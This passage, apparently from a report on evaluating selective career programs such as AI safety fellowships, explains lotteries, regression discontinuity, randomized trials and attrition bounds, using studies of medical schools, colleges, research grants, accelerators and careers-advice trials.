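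Using unsuccessful applicants to medical school as the comparison group would probably also have given the wrong answer, although they look like a better choice. Ketel and colleagues divided the compliers by how many lotteries they were willing to enter. Seventeen years after the first lottery, completing medical school raised annual earnings by about €36,400 for people who would enter only one lottery, €23,600 for those who would enter two and €13,000 for those who would enter three. The last estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Part of the difference arises because people who kept applying started their careers later, but the pattern remained when the researchers counted years from the last lottery instead of the first.

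The three groups earned about the same if they became doctors. Among those who never got in, the people who had kept applying earned more in other careers. Ketel and colleagues tentatively suggest that these people were more motivated in general.

Persistent applicants are also more likely to become doctors, because they enter more draws. Comparing doctors with unsuccessful applicants would therefore overstate the effect of medical school on earnings, since more of the doctors would be persistent people who would have earned more anyway. Matching on grades wouldn't solve this, because two applicants with the same grades may differ in how many times they are willing to apply. This is direct evidence of a selection bias that evaluators usually have to guess at.

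### Selective colleges without a lottery

Selective American colleges don't choose students by lottery, so economists have looked for other ways to find students with similar prospects who attended different colleges. Dale and Krueger (2002), in *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College*, compared students who had applied to and received offers from similar colleges. Students' applications give some indication of their ambition, and their offers reflect what admissions officers saw in essays and references, which researchers seldom have.

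Among these students, those who attended more selective colleges earned about the same as those who attended less selective ones. The higher earnings usually seen among graduates of selective colleges mostly reflected who got in. Dale and Krueger reported an exception for students from low-income families, who earned more if they attended a more selective college. An earlier version of the paper, from 1999, also found that students at colleges with higher tuition later earned more, so the results do not mean that the choice of college made no difference.

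The students chose which offer to accept, and their reasons could bias the estimate in either direction. Someone who turned down a famous college for a cheaper one may have had a scholarship, a family business to join or unusual confidence in succeeding anywhere.

Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, relied instead on how "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the eight in the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford) chose applicants from their waitlists. These choices aren't random, but they can have little to do with how much an applicant will earn, as when a college admits one applicant over another because its orchestra needs a particular instrument.

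To check that the decisions were this arbitrary, the researchers looked at how other Ivy-Plus colleges had judged the same applicants. If a college had admitted the more able people from its waitlist, other colleges should have been more likely to admit them too. They weren't, and their internal ratings of the admitted and rejected applicants were no different. The test is clever, but it assumes that admissions committees at different colleges at least partly agree about merit, so it could miss a quality that only one college noticed.

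Attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of the average flagship public university in the study raised students' chances of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%, according to the current abstract by Chetty and colleagues. (The figure was 60% in the October 2023 version.) It also nearly doubled their chances of attending an elite graduate school and almost tripled their chances of working at a prestigious firm. But admission from the waitlist had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on students' average earnings rank.

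A college can have a large effect on how many students reach the top 1% but only a small effect on their average rank. Suppose that 10 of every 100 students would reach the top 1% after attending a flagship university and 15 would after attending an Ivy-Plus college. If the extra five would otherwise have been at the 95th percentile, each moves up by about 4.5 percentile points. The average rank of all 100 then rises by only about 0.2 points, which would be very hard to detect.

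This arithmetic also explains most of the apparent conflict with Dale and Krueger, who estimated effects only on average earnings. When Chetty and colleagues applied that method to their own data, they again found little effect on average earnings but a substantial one on reaching the top 1%. The two methods have different weaknesses, since one relies on students' choices and the other on colleges', so their agreement is fairly good evidence for this pattern. If a program is meant to produce a few exceptional careers, an evaluation of average outcomes could miss its main effect. Measuring rare outcomes requires very large samples, and Chetty and colleagues had application records for 2.4 million students.

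Here too, ordinary adjustment for test scores, parents' income, race, sex and home state gave estimates close to the waitlist results. The data included admissions test scores, which predict later success well, and tax records that measured everyone's earnings in the same way.

### Programs and people that lotteries leave out

Lottery studies compare applicants who won a place with applicants who lost, so they cannot cover a school that has a place for everyone who applies. In Boston, according to a presentation of *Accountability and Flexibility in Public Schools*, the lottery sample covered 5 of 11 charter middle schools and 4 of 8 charter high schools. Some of the others had closed, and the rest included schools with too few applicants or no usable records. The published article by Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that charters with binding lotteries appeared to produce larger gains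 than other charters. This is what we would expect if parents can recognize good schools, and it means lottery results can overstate how good a whole group of schools is.

Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2024), in *Credible School Value-Added with Undersubscribed School Lotteries*, developed methods for school systems in which only some schools fill their places. They combine the random part of school assignment with value-added models to estimate the quality of schools without their own lotteries. This requires many schools in one assignment system and further assumptions about how students choose among them, so it would not help an evaluator with a single program.

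Programs that admit strictly by score, such as exam schools, have no lottery, so evaluators have to compare applicants on either side of the cutoff. A selective program can still hold a lottery among all applicants who meet its standard, as some summer programs for students have done.

Admission lotteries include only people who applied. In the Dutch data, the applicants who gave up after one attempt had the most to gain from medical school, so the keenest applicants are not always those a program helps most. If a program expanded by recruiting people who would not otherwise have applied, it could help them more or less than it helped the people in past lotteries.

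## Fellowships, exam schools and accelerators: comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

Most selective programs rank their applicants and admit from the top, so evaluators have no lottery to study. But a program with a cutoff of 70 accepts an applicant who scores 70 and rejects one who scores 69, although the two are probably much alike. Regression discontinuity compares applicants just above an admission cutoff with those just below it. It needs only application scores and later outcomes, and economists have used it to study research grants, exam schools, a teaching program and a startup accelerator.

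### From scores to an estimate

Suppose the invented fellowship scores every application from 0 to 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Without the program, an applicant's percentage chance of getting a safety job is their score minus 10, so someone who scores 70 has a 60% chance. The program raises that chance by 15 percentage points for everyone it admits. Fellows score 75 on average and rejected applicants score 40, so, as before, 80% of fellows and 30% of rejected applicants get safety jobs.

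An evaluator who knows only the scores and outcomes can recover the 15 points in four steps:

1. Choose a bandwidth, which is how far from the cutoff an applicant's score can be. Here it is 10 points, so she keeps everyone who scored between 60 and 80.
2. Among the rejected applicants in this range, fit a line relating the score to the share with safety jobs. Extended to the cutoff, the line reaches 60%.
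3. Fit a separate line for the fellows in this range. At the cutoff, it starts at 75%.
4. Subtract one from the other. The jump of 15 points is the estimated effect.

In one equation, with *s* for the score and *D* equal to 1 for people above the cutoff and 0 for everyone else, the two lines are

outcome = *a* + *b*(*s* − 70) + *D* × [*τ* + *d*(*s* − 70)]

where *a* is the height of the lower line at the cutoff, *b* is its slope, *d* is the difference between the slopes and *τ* is the jump.

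The lines matter because even applicants near the cutoff differ a little. If scores are evenly spread, the rejected applicants in this range average 65 and the fellows average 75, so 55% of the rejected applicants and 80% of the fellows get safety jobs. Selection bias accounts for 10 points of this 25-percentage-point gap. Narrowing the bandwidth to two score points reduces the gap in job rates to 17 percentage points, but leaves few people to compare. A wide bandwidth includes more people, but a straight line may fit them badly, and the evaluator can mistake a curve for a jump at the cutoff.

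The design assumes that, without the program, average outcomes would change smoothly with the score, with no jump at 70. People who score 69 and 70 don't have to be identical. The assumption would fail if, say, another fellowship automatically accepted everyone above the same cutoff, because the measured jump would then include the effects of both programs.

Many programs do not follow their cutoff strictly, a case economists call a fuzzy design. If 10% of applicants just below the cutoff attend and 70% of those just above it do, crossing the cutoff raises attendance by 60 percentage points. As with a lottery, the evaluator divides the jump in outcomes by 0.6 to get the effect on compliers at the cutoff.

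### Signs that someone has adjusted the scores

The design fails if staff can move particular applicants across the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 70 and about 20 applicants get each score from 65 to 75, except that only 8 get 69 and 32 get 70. Someone has probably been raising favored applicants from 69 to 70. These applicants may have had better prospects than those left at 69, which would produce a jump in outcomes at the cutoff even if the program did nothing. Evaluators therefore count the applicants at each score and look for a pile-up at or just above the cutoff.

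Researchers also run placebo tests, for example by looking for a jump at the cutoff in the number of papers applicants had published before applying. They can also repeat the analysis at false cutoffs, such as 60 or 80, where there should be no jump. An estimate that changes greatly with the bandwidth is another warning sign.

When the score is a rank, counting the applicants just above and below the cutoff cannot reveal whether a committee moved someone across it. Every competition has one applicant in tenth place and one in eleventh, so the counts stay the same even if a committee swapped them. The evaluator has to rely on the applicants' earlier records instead.

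Even honest officials can undermine a cutoff comparison when they use discretion. Officials in the NIH postdoctoral fellowship program, as noted earlier, sometimes departed from the order of the review scores. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* used data from that program and found that the scores predicted good science and later research independence better than the staff's discretionary choices did. It also warned that regression discontinuity does not fit the way many science funders make decisions. If officials decide where to stop after seeing the list, or pass over people for reasons they don't record, an evaluator may have no real cutoff to use.

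### How close the estimates come to randomized trials

Researchers can test the design with a within-study comparison. For example, they can take a randomized trial in which everyone has a score, pick a cutoff, and discard the controls above it and the participants below it. The remaining people resemble the applicants to a program that admitted by score. The researchers then estimate the jump in outcomes at the cutoff and compare it with the trial's result for people near the same score.

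Chaplin, Cook and colleagues (2018) combined 15 such comparisons in *The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design* and estimated that the average bias was less than 0.01 standard deviations. For the fellowship, where about 65% of people would get safety jobs anyway, that is less than half a percentage point in the share who get them.

Large errors in opposite directions could cancel out in the average, as they did in the job-training studies. To estimate the bias in each study, Chaplin and colleagues used shrinkage, which pulls each result toward the overall average to reduce the effect of noise. The estimated bias was then below 0.07 standard deviations in every study, or about 3 percentage points in the fellowship example. But the estimates varied substantially before shrinkage, and the researchers advised caution in interpreting any single one. An earlier version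 of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Within-Study-Comparisons Comparing Regression Discontinuity to Random Assignment* (2016), included 231 contrasts from 14 studies.

This record is much better than that of the comparison groups in the job-training studies. An evaluator who knows the admission rule and has enough applicants near the cutoff has good reason to trust the design. Estimates from small programs are less reliable, because the design needs a considerably larger sample than a lottery does. Tests that impose an artificial cutoff on a trial also can't show whether manipulation would bias the results, since no official had a motive to move applicants across a cutoff that didn't exist yet.

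### Marginal applicants and everyone else

Even a perfect estimate of the jump at 70 applies only to marginal applicants, those who score close to the cutoff. The invented fellowship raises everyone's chance of a safety job by 15 percentage points, but a real one might help some applicants more than others. An applicant who scores 95 already has an 85% chance without the program, so it can add at most 15 points and may well add fewer. Or it might do more for its strongest fellows, if they get the best mentors or go on to found organizations.

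Marginal applicants are the right people to study when a funder is deciding whether to pay for ten more places, since those places would go to people like them. An estimate based on these applicants is less useful for deciding whether the whole program should exist.

Exam schools partly avoid the problem, because different schools have different cutoffs. These are public high schools that choose pupils largely by test score, so their pupils do far better than those at other schools. *The Elite Illusion* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak, 2014) studied applicants to heavily oversubscribed exam schools in Boston and New York. Pupils who just made a school's cutoff had much higher-achieving classmates than those who just missed it.

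Better classmates and a famous school had little effect on test scores. This was true even for the highest-ability marginal applicants, those near the cutoffs of the most selective schools, and for applicants comfortably above a cutoff. However, attending a Boston exam school seemed to modestly raise minority applicants' high school English scores, and a small group of ninth-grade applicants appeared to do better on the SAT Reasoning test.

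So the large gap between exam school pupils and others mostly reflects which pupils were admitted. Some applicants who just missed the cutoff for one exam school went to another, so the comparison is partly between selective schools and doesn't show that schooling makes no difference. The result also concerns test scores, while the waitlist study of Ivy-Plus colleges found its largest effects on elite careers.

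### Grants and programs that changed careers

A Dutch grant program shows that a program can both select strong applicants and have a large effect on them. Since 2000, the Netherlands' national research council has awarded about €2.4 billion to 3,660 researchers. Its early-career grant, the Veni, gives recent PhDs up to €250,000. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants whom reviewers had ranked just above and just below the funding line. The council followed the rankings strictly, so every winner scored higher than every loser in the same competition.

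| Outcome | Two ranks just below the line | Two ranks just above the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Eight years after the competition, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the near misses, not counting the Veni itself. The gap had been about €40,000 after four years.

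Two checks supported the design. Applicants' publications and citations from before the competition rose steadily with rank but did not jump at the cutoff. Later funding did jump there, but it did not differ significantly between neighboring ranks elsewhere in the list. Bol and colleagues found that the best and worst applicants differed by about €450,000 in later funding. The jump at the cutoff was 40% of that, which is still a large effect, but someone who attributed the whole difference to winning would have estimated an effect two and a half times as large as the jump.

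A later replication, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, found a much smaller effect across 14 programs at six funders in Europe and North America. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of those who won funding went on to win a later grant, compared with 15% of those who did not. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, an effect of about 3 percentage points before rounding, so most of the 11-point gap among all applicants was selection bias.

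That smaller estimate is uncertain. Of 40,369 early-career applicants, only 1,699 were close enough to a funding line to use, and the replicators' model gave about a 9% chance that the true effect was zero or negative. Most of the funders had no strict cutoff, so the researchers estimated where the line lay and compared the five funded and five unfunded applicants nearest to it. If a panel had a good reason to prefer one of two applicants with similar scores, that reason could still bias the comparison, although the two groups had similar ages and publication records.

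Results also differed by funder. In Luxembourg, 46% of narrow winners and 14% of near misses later won another grant. At Canada's main health research funder, 38% of narrow winners and 50% of near misses did, though that difference could easily be chance. The Dutch result is credible for the Netherlands, but it would be a poor predictor of a fellowship's results elsewhere.

American postdoctoral fellowships seem to have had moderate effects. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used all applications to the NIH program from 1980 to 2000. A fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, a 20% increase, which implies a baseline of about five. Ordinary regression and regression discontinuity gave similar answers, so ordinary regression had little selection bias in this case.

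*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* followed people who applied to the same program between 1996 and 2008. It estimated that a fellowship raised the chance of winning a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of winning an R01, the standard grant for an independent researcher, by 4.6 to 6.1 points. These gains are worthwhile, but most fellows who later won an NIH award would have won one without the fellowship, unless such awards were very rare among fellows.

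Teach For America is closer to a program that recruits people into a field. It places college graduates as teachers in low-income American schools for two years. Will Dobbie and Roland Fryer surveyed its applicants online and compared those on either side of the selection cutoff. Participants were more likely to work in education afterward and more optimistic about the life chances of poor children. Many applicants must already have cared about education, but the program still seems to have changed what some of them did. The main weakness is that former participants may have been more willing to answer the survey than rejected applicants.

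Alumni's achievements alone don't show which of these programs had larger effects. Exam school graduates and Veni winners are both impressive, but among applicants near the cutoff, exam schools had little effect on test scores, while the Veni grant accounted for a good part of winners' career success.

### Money, training and the credential

A fellowship usually provides money, training and a line on a résumé. Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff normally measures only their combined effect, but some of these studies offer clues about which part mattered.

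In the Dutch case, more or better published research does not seem to explain the winners' success. Publications and citations did not jump at the funding line, either before or after the competition. But the winners applied for the mid-career grant more often, and those who applied succeeded more often. In the table, 25% of the near misses who applied won the grant (10 out of 40), compared with 44% of the narrow winners (26 out of 59). If the narrow winners had applied at their actual rate but succeeded only as often as the near misses, about 15% of them would have won. More frequent applications therefore explain about 5 of the 16 points, and the higher success rate about 11.

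That split is only rough, because the people who chose to reapply may have differed between the two groups, but it is consistent with reviewers being impressed by the earlier award. Bol and colleagues favor this explanation, but note that the grant may also have given winners the time to write better proposals. The replication gives less support to the idea that the earlier award impressed reviewers. In its model, earlier winners applied more often but did not get higher review scores. An applicant of average quality had a 36% chance of reapplying within five years after a success and a 29% chance after a failure.

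If the Dutch effect came mainly from the credential, much of it may be displacement, since mid-career grants and professorships are limited in number. Losing may also have discouraged applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff. A comparison at the cutoff cannot separate the benefit of winning from the harm of losing. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came so that good researchers don't give up.

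Money alone can have little effect. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, estimated that a standard NIH research grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one additional publication. A postdoctoral fellowship produced the same gain and costs far less. (The wider NIH training program that includes the fellowships spent about $46,000 per researcher in 2008, based on totals in NBER's *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (2018).) A likely reason is control-group substitution, since an established scientist who is turned down for one grant can often find another, while a new PhD may have fewer options.

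*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) is the best attempt to separate the effects of money from those of training. It studies Start-Up Chile, a government accelerator that takes about 100 young companies at a time for six months. Every company gets about $40,000 and shared office space, and the government takes no stake. Some companies then pitch to judges, who choose about 20 for what the paper calls the entrepreneurship school. Those companies have monthly half-hour meetings with staff, peers and industry experts, who set goals with them and hold them to account. They also meet prominent visitors and appear in the program's publicity.

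This gave the researchers two cutoffs. At the application cutoff, they could compare companies that got the money and office space with companies that got neither, using data on 3,258 applicants in seven cohorts, of whom 616 took part. At the pitch cutoff, all the companies already had the money and office space, so a jump in outcomes would reflect the school's effect. These data covered 276 companies in four cohorts, of which 59 got into the school.

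The money and office space had no detectable effect on fundraising, size or survival. Over the next 4.75 years, the school raised the probability of securing more financing by 21%, tripled the average amount raised from about $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled the average number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8. Each of these effects was about 0.3 standard deviations.

These results do not establish that training works and money does not. Every company that attended the school also got the money, so the school may help only companies that can afford to act on its advice. The companies near the two cutoffs also differed, since those near the pitch cutoff had already gotten into the program and competed again. A modest effect of the money could also have gone undetected.

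The school also combined training with a credential. Half an hour a month is not much teaching, and the chosen companies were the program's poster children, so some of the investors' interest may have come from the publicity. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee acknowledge that certification may be part of the effect. They also tested whether losing the pitch competition had demotivated the other companies, and found little sign of it but could not rule it out. With only 59 companies in the school, the exact sizes of the effects deserve less confidence than the finding that it helped. (Leatherbee was on the program's advisory board during the research.)

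### When near misses leave the field

A fair comparison at the cutoff can become unfair if some people later disappear from the data. A 2019 study by Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang compared young scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. A near miss predicted a more than 10% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. But the near misses who stayed published more highly cited work than the narrow winners. Many readers took this as evidence that early failure makes scientists stronger.

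Another explanation is that the weaker near misses left. If failure drives out the less able or less determined near misses, those who remain will look better than the applicants who narrowly succeeded, even if nobody improved. This is differential attrition, and it can bias the comparison even if the two groups were equal at the cutoff, because some of the original applicants are no longer included.

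Wang and his coauthors anticipated this objection. They removed the narrow winners with the least-cited work until both groups had lost the same share of people, then compared the rest. The near misses still did better. The researchers called this test conservative because discarding only the weakest winners makes the remaining winners look as good as possible.

The replication across six funders shows how the test can fail. Suppose there are 100 near misses and 100 narrow winners, with the same spread of ability, and each group is ranked from 1 (weakest) to 100 (strongest). Only the ten best near misses apply for another grant, so their average rank is 95.5. Twenty winners apply again regardless of ability, so their ranks might be 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100. Removing the ten weakest leaves ten winners with an average rank of 77.5. The groups are now the same size, but the near misses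 look much better, even though missing the first grant did not improve any of them. The test works only if the winners who left did so for the same reasons as the near misses who left.

In the replicators' own data, among people who applied again five years later, near misses had a higher citation rate in the meantime than narrow winners (6.35 against 3.90, where 1 is average for a paper's field and year). But the two groups had similar citation rates when the replicators included everyone who had been near the funding line, whether or not they applied again. The apparent advantage also disappeared among people who applied again after ten years. One of the paper's peer reviewers noted that the result seemed to come mainly from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund.

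These findings make attrition the more likely explanation for the NIH study's result, but they do not refute the study, which covered a different funder and measured highly cited papers instead of average citations. Failure may still motivate some people, but there is little evidence that it helps near misses as a group.

Evaluators can easily make the same mistake with a fellowship. If they compare only the alumni and rejected applicants who still work in the field, they leave out everyone who quit. If rejection leads less committed applicants to quit, a useful program could then look worthless or even harmful. Evaluators should instead follow everyone who was near the cutoff when admissions decisions were made, and record those who leave the field as having left.

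## Randomized trials of small, selective career programs

A cutoff comparison uses only the applicants close to the cutoff, and a program that admits 20 people has very few of them. A lottery among all the applicants such a program considers good enough provides more information, because the comparison includes all of them. A handful of career programs have run such lotteries. Their applicants were mostly educated people who had sought the program out, so they resemble AI safety fellows more closely than the job seekers in the training trials do.

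### A mentoring workshop for economists

CeMENT is a two-day workshop for women in junior faculty jobs, run by a committee of the American Economic Association. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) evaluated the workshops of 2004, 2006 and 2008. Participants met in groups of four or five with one or two senior economists and spent about an hour on each person's paper or grant proposal. They also attended panels on subjects such as publishing and tenure.

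More than 80 women applied to each workshop. The organizers removed incomplete and unsuitable applications, grouped the rest by research area and held a lottery within each group, taking perhaps five women out of eight. Over the three workshops, 126 women got a place and 91 did not.

The researchers took outcomes from the women's CVs, which they requested or found online. If they couldn't find a recent CV, they searched public databases for articles and federal grants. Most of the women without a recent CV had left the tenure track, so a study limited to women with one would have missed many of the worst career outcomes.

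The 2006 draw was unlucky. Every applicant from a top-ten department won a place. Largely as a result, 11.1% of all participants had already published in one of the four leading economics journals before the workshop, compared with 2.3% of the controls. The table shows how much this head start affected the estimates, in percentage points, for the share of women with any publication in those journals:

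| Follow-up | Women compared | Raw gap | Gap adjusted for earlier record | Gap in change since application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 217 | 10.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 years | 145 | 19.5 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| 5 years | 79 | 25.2 | 20.0 | 22.6 |

After one year, nearly all of the gap between participants and controls was due to the participants' better records before the workshops. The five-year figures are more convincing because they come only from the 2004 workshop, whose participants and controls had similar records beforehand. At five years, those participants had about 2.7 more publications than the controls after adjustment.

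The estimates are still imprecise: the adjusted five-year gap is 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 39 points. It would be surprising if two days of meetings had a 20-point effect, so an effect near the bottom of the range is more plausible.

Among the 2004 applicants, the gap between the two groups in how much they had changed since applying grew from 4 points after one year to 14 after three and 23 after five. Blau and colleagues argue that the small first-year gap is evidence against the participants having been on a better path from the start. It is only weak evidence, because economics journals are slow. If the winners of the draw happened to have better unpublished papers in 2004, that advantage would also have taken years to appear.

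In 2010 it was too early to measure tenure. In the same team's final evaluation, published in 2020, Donna Ginther and her coauthors found that women who had won a place were more likely to have stayed in academia and to have tenure at a highly ranked department. An evaluator who had stopped after one year would have found little difference between the women who won a place and those who did not.

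### Lotteries that spare the strongest applicants

Selective programs often object to lotteries because they don't want to reject their best applicants. *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) studied three programs that avoided this problem. An elite technical university ran them for high school students from groups underrepresented in science and engineering. The programs lasted one week, six weeks or six months, and were either on campus or online.

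In 2015 and 2016, according to J-PAL, the students the selection committee ranked highest all got a place, and the lottery decided only which of the three programs they attended. It assigned the remaining students to either the online program or the control group. The 2014 lottery used three ranked groups instead of two. J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation* reports a total sample of 2,084 students.

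Students offered a place were more likely to attend and graduate from elite colleges and to earn a degree in science or engineering. In an earlier version of the paper, Cohodes and colleagues reported that the most intensive program raised the share of students who earned such a degree within four years by 33%. Most of this evidence came from the university's admissions records and a national college enrollment database, so it did not depend on students answering a survey.

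The effect on pay is less certain, because the researchers predicted earnings from students' colleges and degrees instead of measuring what they earned. The current version of the paper gives a predicted gain of 3% to 15%. The earlier version gave 2% to 6%, but that estimate included only the shift toward science and engineering degrees.

Guaranteeing places for the strongest students also limits what the lottery can measure. In 2015 and 2016, every top-ranked student was offered a program, so researchers could use the lottery to compare programs for these students but not to measure how much any program helped them. Suppose the online program raises the graduation rate of lower-ranked students by 4 percentage points, and the six-week program raises the rate of top-ranked students by 5 points more than the online program does. The six-week program's total effect on top-ranked students is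 9 points only if the online program also raises their graduation rate by 4 points. They may well gain less from it, since many would have done well anyway.

YouWiN!, a business plan competition in Nigeria, also gave grants to its top scorers outright and assigned the remaining grants by lottery among other strong applicants. David McKenzie's 2017 evaluation found that winning the lottery led to more new businesses, better business survival and more employees. The outright winners had no counterparts in the control group, so their success can't be used to estimate the effect of the grants. Fellowships could use the same arrangement, known as a tie-breaker design.

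Dare IT, a Polish organization that helps women move into technology jobs, has an aim closer to that of a fellowship. Susan Athey and Emil Palikot evaluated two of its programs in 2022. One gave participants mentors who already worked in technology, and the other had them complete projects they could show to employers. Both programs had more applicants than places and admitted applicants at random, and both raised the share who found technology jobs. Because the trials were separate and had different applicants, a larger effect in one would not show that its program was better.

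### Two trials of careers advice for animal advocates

Animal Advocacy Careers, a small charity that helps people find work that reduces animal suffering, ran the trials that come closest to testing AI safety programs. The charity is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many AI safety programs recruit from the same movement.

The charity tested advising calls that lasted about an hour and an online course that lasted about nine weeks and ended with help making a career plan. For each service, it randomly invited half the applicants and sent the others an apology.

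| | Advising calls | Online course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited | 68 | 161 |
| Control group | 66 | 160 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 did at least a tenth of the course, and 42 finished it |

Animal Advocacy Careers registered both trials in advance, which makes it harder to choose the outcomes that happen to look best. Six months after people applied, it surveyed them on four measures:

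- attitudes, such as their views on which causes matter most
- changes in plans for study, internships and jobs
- actions, such as applying for a position or starting a new role
- how much their expected impact had changed, in their own judgment

In the calls trial, the share of people who said they had started a new role that could help animals was about 10 percentage points higher in the invited group than in the control group. The differences were similar for the shares who reported in-depth conversations about their careers or a large change in their giving or volunteering. The invited group also rated their own expected impact about a quarter of a step higher on the answer scale, where one step might be from "no change or very similar impact" to "somewhat higher impact". In the course trial, the share who had made small changes to their long-term career plans was about 20 percentage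 points higher in the treatment group than in the control group.

Neither service had a clear effect on attitudes. The effect of the calls on career plans was not statistically significant either, though it was about as large as the effect of the course.

Groups this small fairly often differ by 10 percentage points by chance. Even if all 134 applicants for calls had answered, the standard error of a 10-point gap would have been roughly 7 to 9 points. The charity also made eight main comparisons, four in each trial. If neither service had any effect and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result would be about one in three (1 − 0.95⁸). The measures probably overlap, so the real chance is somewhat lower.

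Rethink Priorities, a research organization, reanalyzed the data with different methods. The effects were about the same size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers reported this in a footnote and said that its own further regressions had somewhat reassured it that the services caused the differences. The trials could easily have missed a useful effect, so the reanalysis doesn't show that the services failed. But a result is weak support for a program if its significance depends on which reasonable method is used.

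Some of the measures also favored the invited group. One measured action was joining a directory of people interested in animal advocacy, which an adviser could suggest during the call. People who received an hour of free advice may also feel some pressure to tell the adviser's organization that their plans have changed.

To get around such problems, the charity also looked up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied. It described the results as promising for both services, but said that its coding was subjective and that the period was probably too short for most people to have acted on new plans.

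### When the control group stops answering

Many people in both trials did not complete the second survey, and more of them were in the control groups. This problem, called differential attrition, probably also distorted the study of near misses at the NIH. If an invitation affects who answers the survey, the respondents in the two groups are no longer comparable, even if the groups were assigned at random.

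The direction of the resulting error is hard to guess. Controls who answered a survey from an organization that had turned them away may have been unusually committed to helping animals. If so, they would have made progress without any service, making the calls look less useful than they were. But controls who had found good jobs elsewhere may have been too busy to reply, which would make the calls look more useful than they were.

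David Reinstein, who had given feedback on a draft of the write-up, commented on the published version that the attrition left him unsure whether the services had any effect. He recalled that respondents in the two groups also differed on traits recorded before the services began. The services couldn't have caused those differences, so they suggest attrition or chance differences from the random assignment.

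He suggested Lee bounds, a method David Lee published in 2009. The evaluator calculates the lowest and highest effects consistent with the answers received, without guessing how the missing people fared.

Suppose a fellowship invites 50 people and keeps 50 as controls. Six months later, 45 of the invited people but only 25 of the controls answer a survey, a difference in response rates of 40 percentage points. Among those who answer, 27 invited people (60%) and 10 controls (40%) have a new job in the field, so the apparent effect is 20 percentage points.

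Lee's method assumes that an invitation can make people more willing to answer but never less willing. Since 25 controls answered, about 25 of the invited people would also have answered if they had been controls. The other 20 answered only because they were invited, and they have no counterparts among the controls who replied. In general, if *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the response rates of the invited group and the controls, the share of invited respondents to remove is

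(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁ = (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.9 = 44%

or 20 of the 45. Nobody knows which 20 they are, so the evaluator tries both extremes:

| Who the 20 extra respondents are | Remaining invited people with new jobs | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 people with new jobs | 7 of 25 (28%) | −12 points |
| The same mix as the other respondents | 15 of 25 (60%) | +20 points |
| All 18 people without new jobs, and 2 with | 25 of 25 (100%) | +60 points |

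The effect could therefore be anywhere from −12 to +60 points. This range doesn't account for chance in such small groups, and it applies only to people who would answer whether or not they were invited.

Now suppose that 40 controls answer and 40% of them again have new jobs. The evaluator has to remove only five invited people, and the range narrows to between +15 and +27.5 points. With 15 more answers, a result that showed almost nothing now shows a benefit.

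The assumption behind the bounds can also fail. Only 44% of the people invited to the animal advocacy course completed at least 70% of it. Someone who enrolled and soon quit might be embarrassed to answer the organizers' survey, and might have been more likely to answer if they had been in the control group. The bounds would then be wrong, and we couldn't tell from the response rates alone.

### Keeping everyone in the study

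Paying people to answer is the simplest remedy. Reinstein thought that large enough rewards could get nearly everyone to respond, perhaps even in the groups already studied. Paying $200 each to 50 fellows and 50 controls would cost $20,000, half of the $40,000 that the hypothetical fellowship from the first section spends on a single fellow. Both groups have to be paid the same amount, and payment doesn't stop people from telling the organizers what they want to hear.

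A program can also promise the control group a place later, which gives them a reason to stay in touch and softens the rejection. But the trial can then measure effects only until the controls enter the program. If CeMENT had admitted its controls to another workshop after one year, the trial would have ended before the benefits appeared. A waitlist is therefore much better suited to a short course meant to change what people know or plan within months than to a fellowship meant to change where they work several years later.

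Public records avoid most of the nonresponse problem because nobody has to answer a survey. Evaluators tracked the economists through CVs and publication databases, and the high school students through enrollment records. For AI safety researchers, an evaluator could use published papers and the staff pages of research organizations.

LinkedIn is less complete, since some people have no profile and others leave an old job on it for years. A careers adviser may also encourage people to update their profiles, so the invited group could appear to have made more progress only because its profiles were more up to date. Reinstein recommended that future trials consider admitting only people with LinkedIn accounts. He also wanted the jobs judged by an AI tool or by an outside rater who didn't know which group anyone was in.

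A lottery can still be used to measure a program's effects years after a first survey has gone badly. Someone could look up the current jobs of all 455 people who applied for the two animal advocacy services and compare the groups created by the draws. Some people in the control groups may have used the charity's later services, which would tend to shrink the difference between the groups. Even so, five or six years is a better period than six months for judging whether advice changed people's careers.

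### Favorable feedback and later effects

At the end of 2020, before the trial results were in, Animal Advocacy Careers was quite pleased with the feedback on both its calls and its course. The results showed no measurable effect of either service on people's attitudes six months after they applied. These findings are compatible, because a call can be pleasant and useful without changing what someone believes, and most people who asked for one already knew the ideas of effective altruism fairly well. Animal Advocacy Careers similarly argued that people who already held the right attitudes might still not have found the right career.

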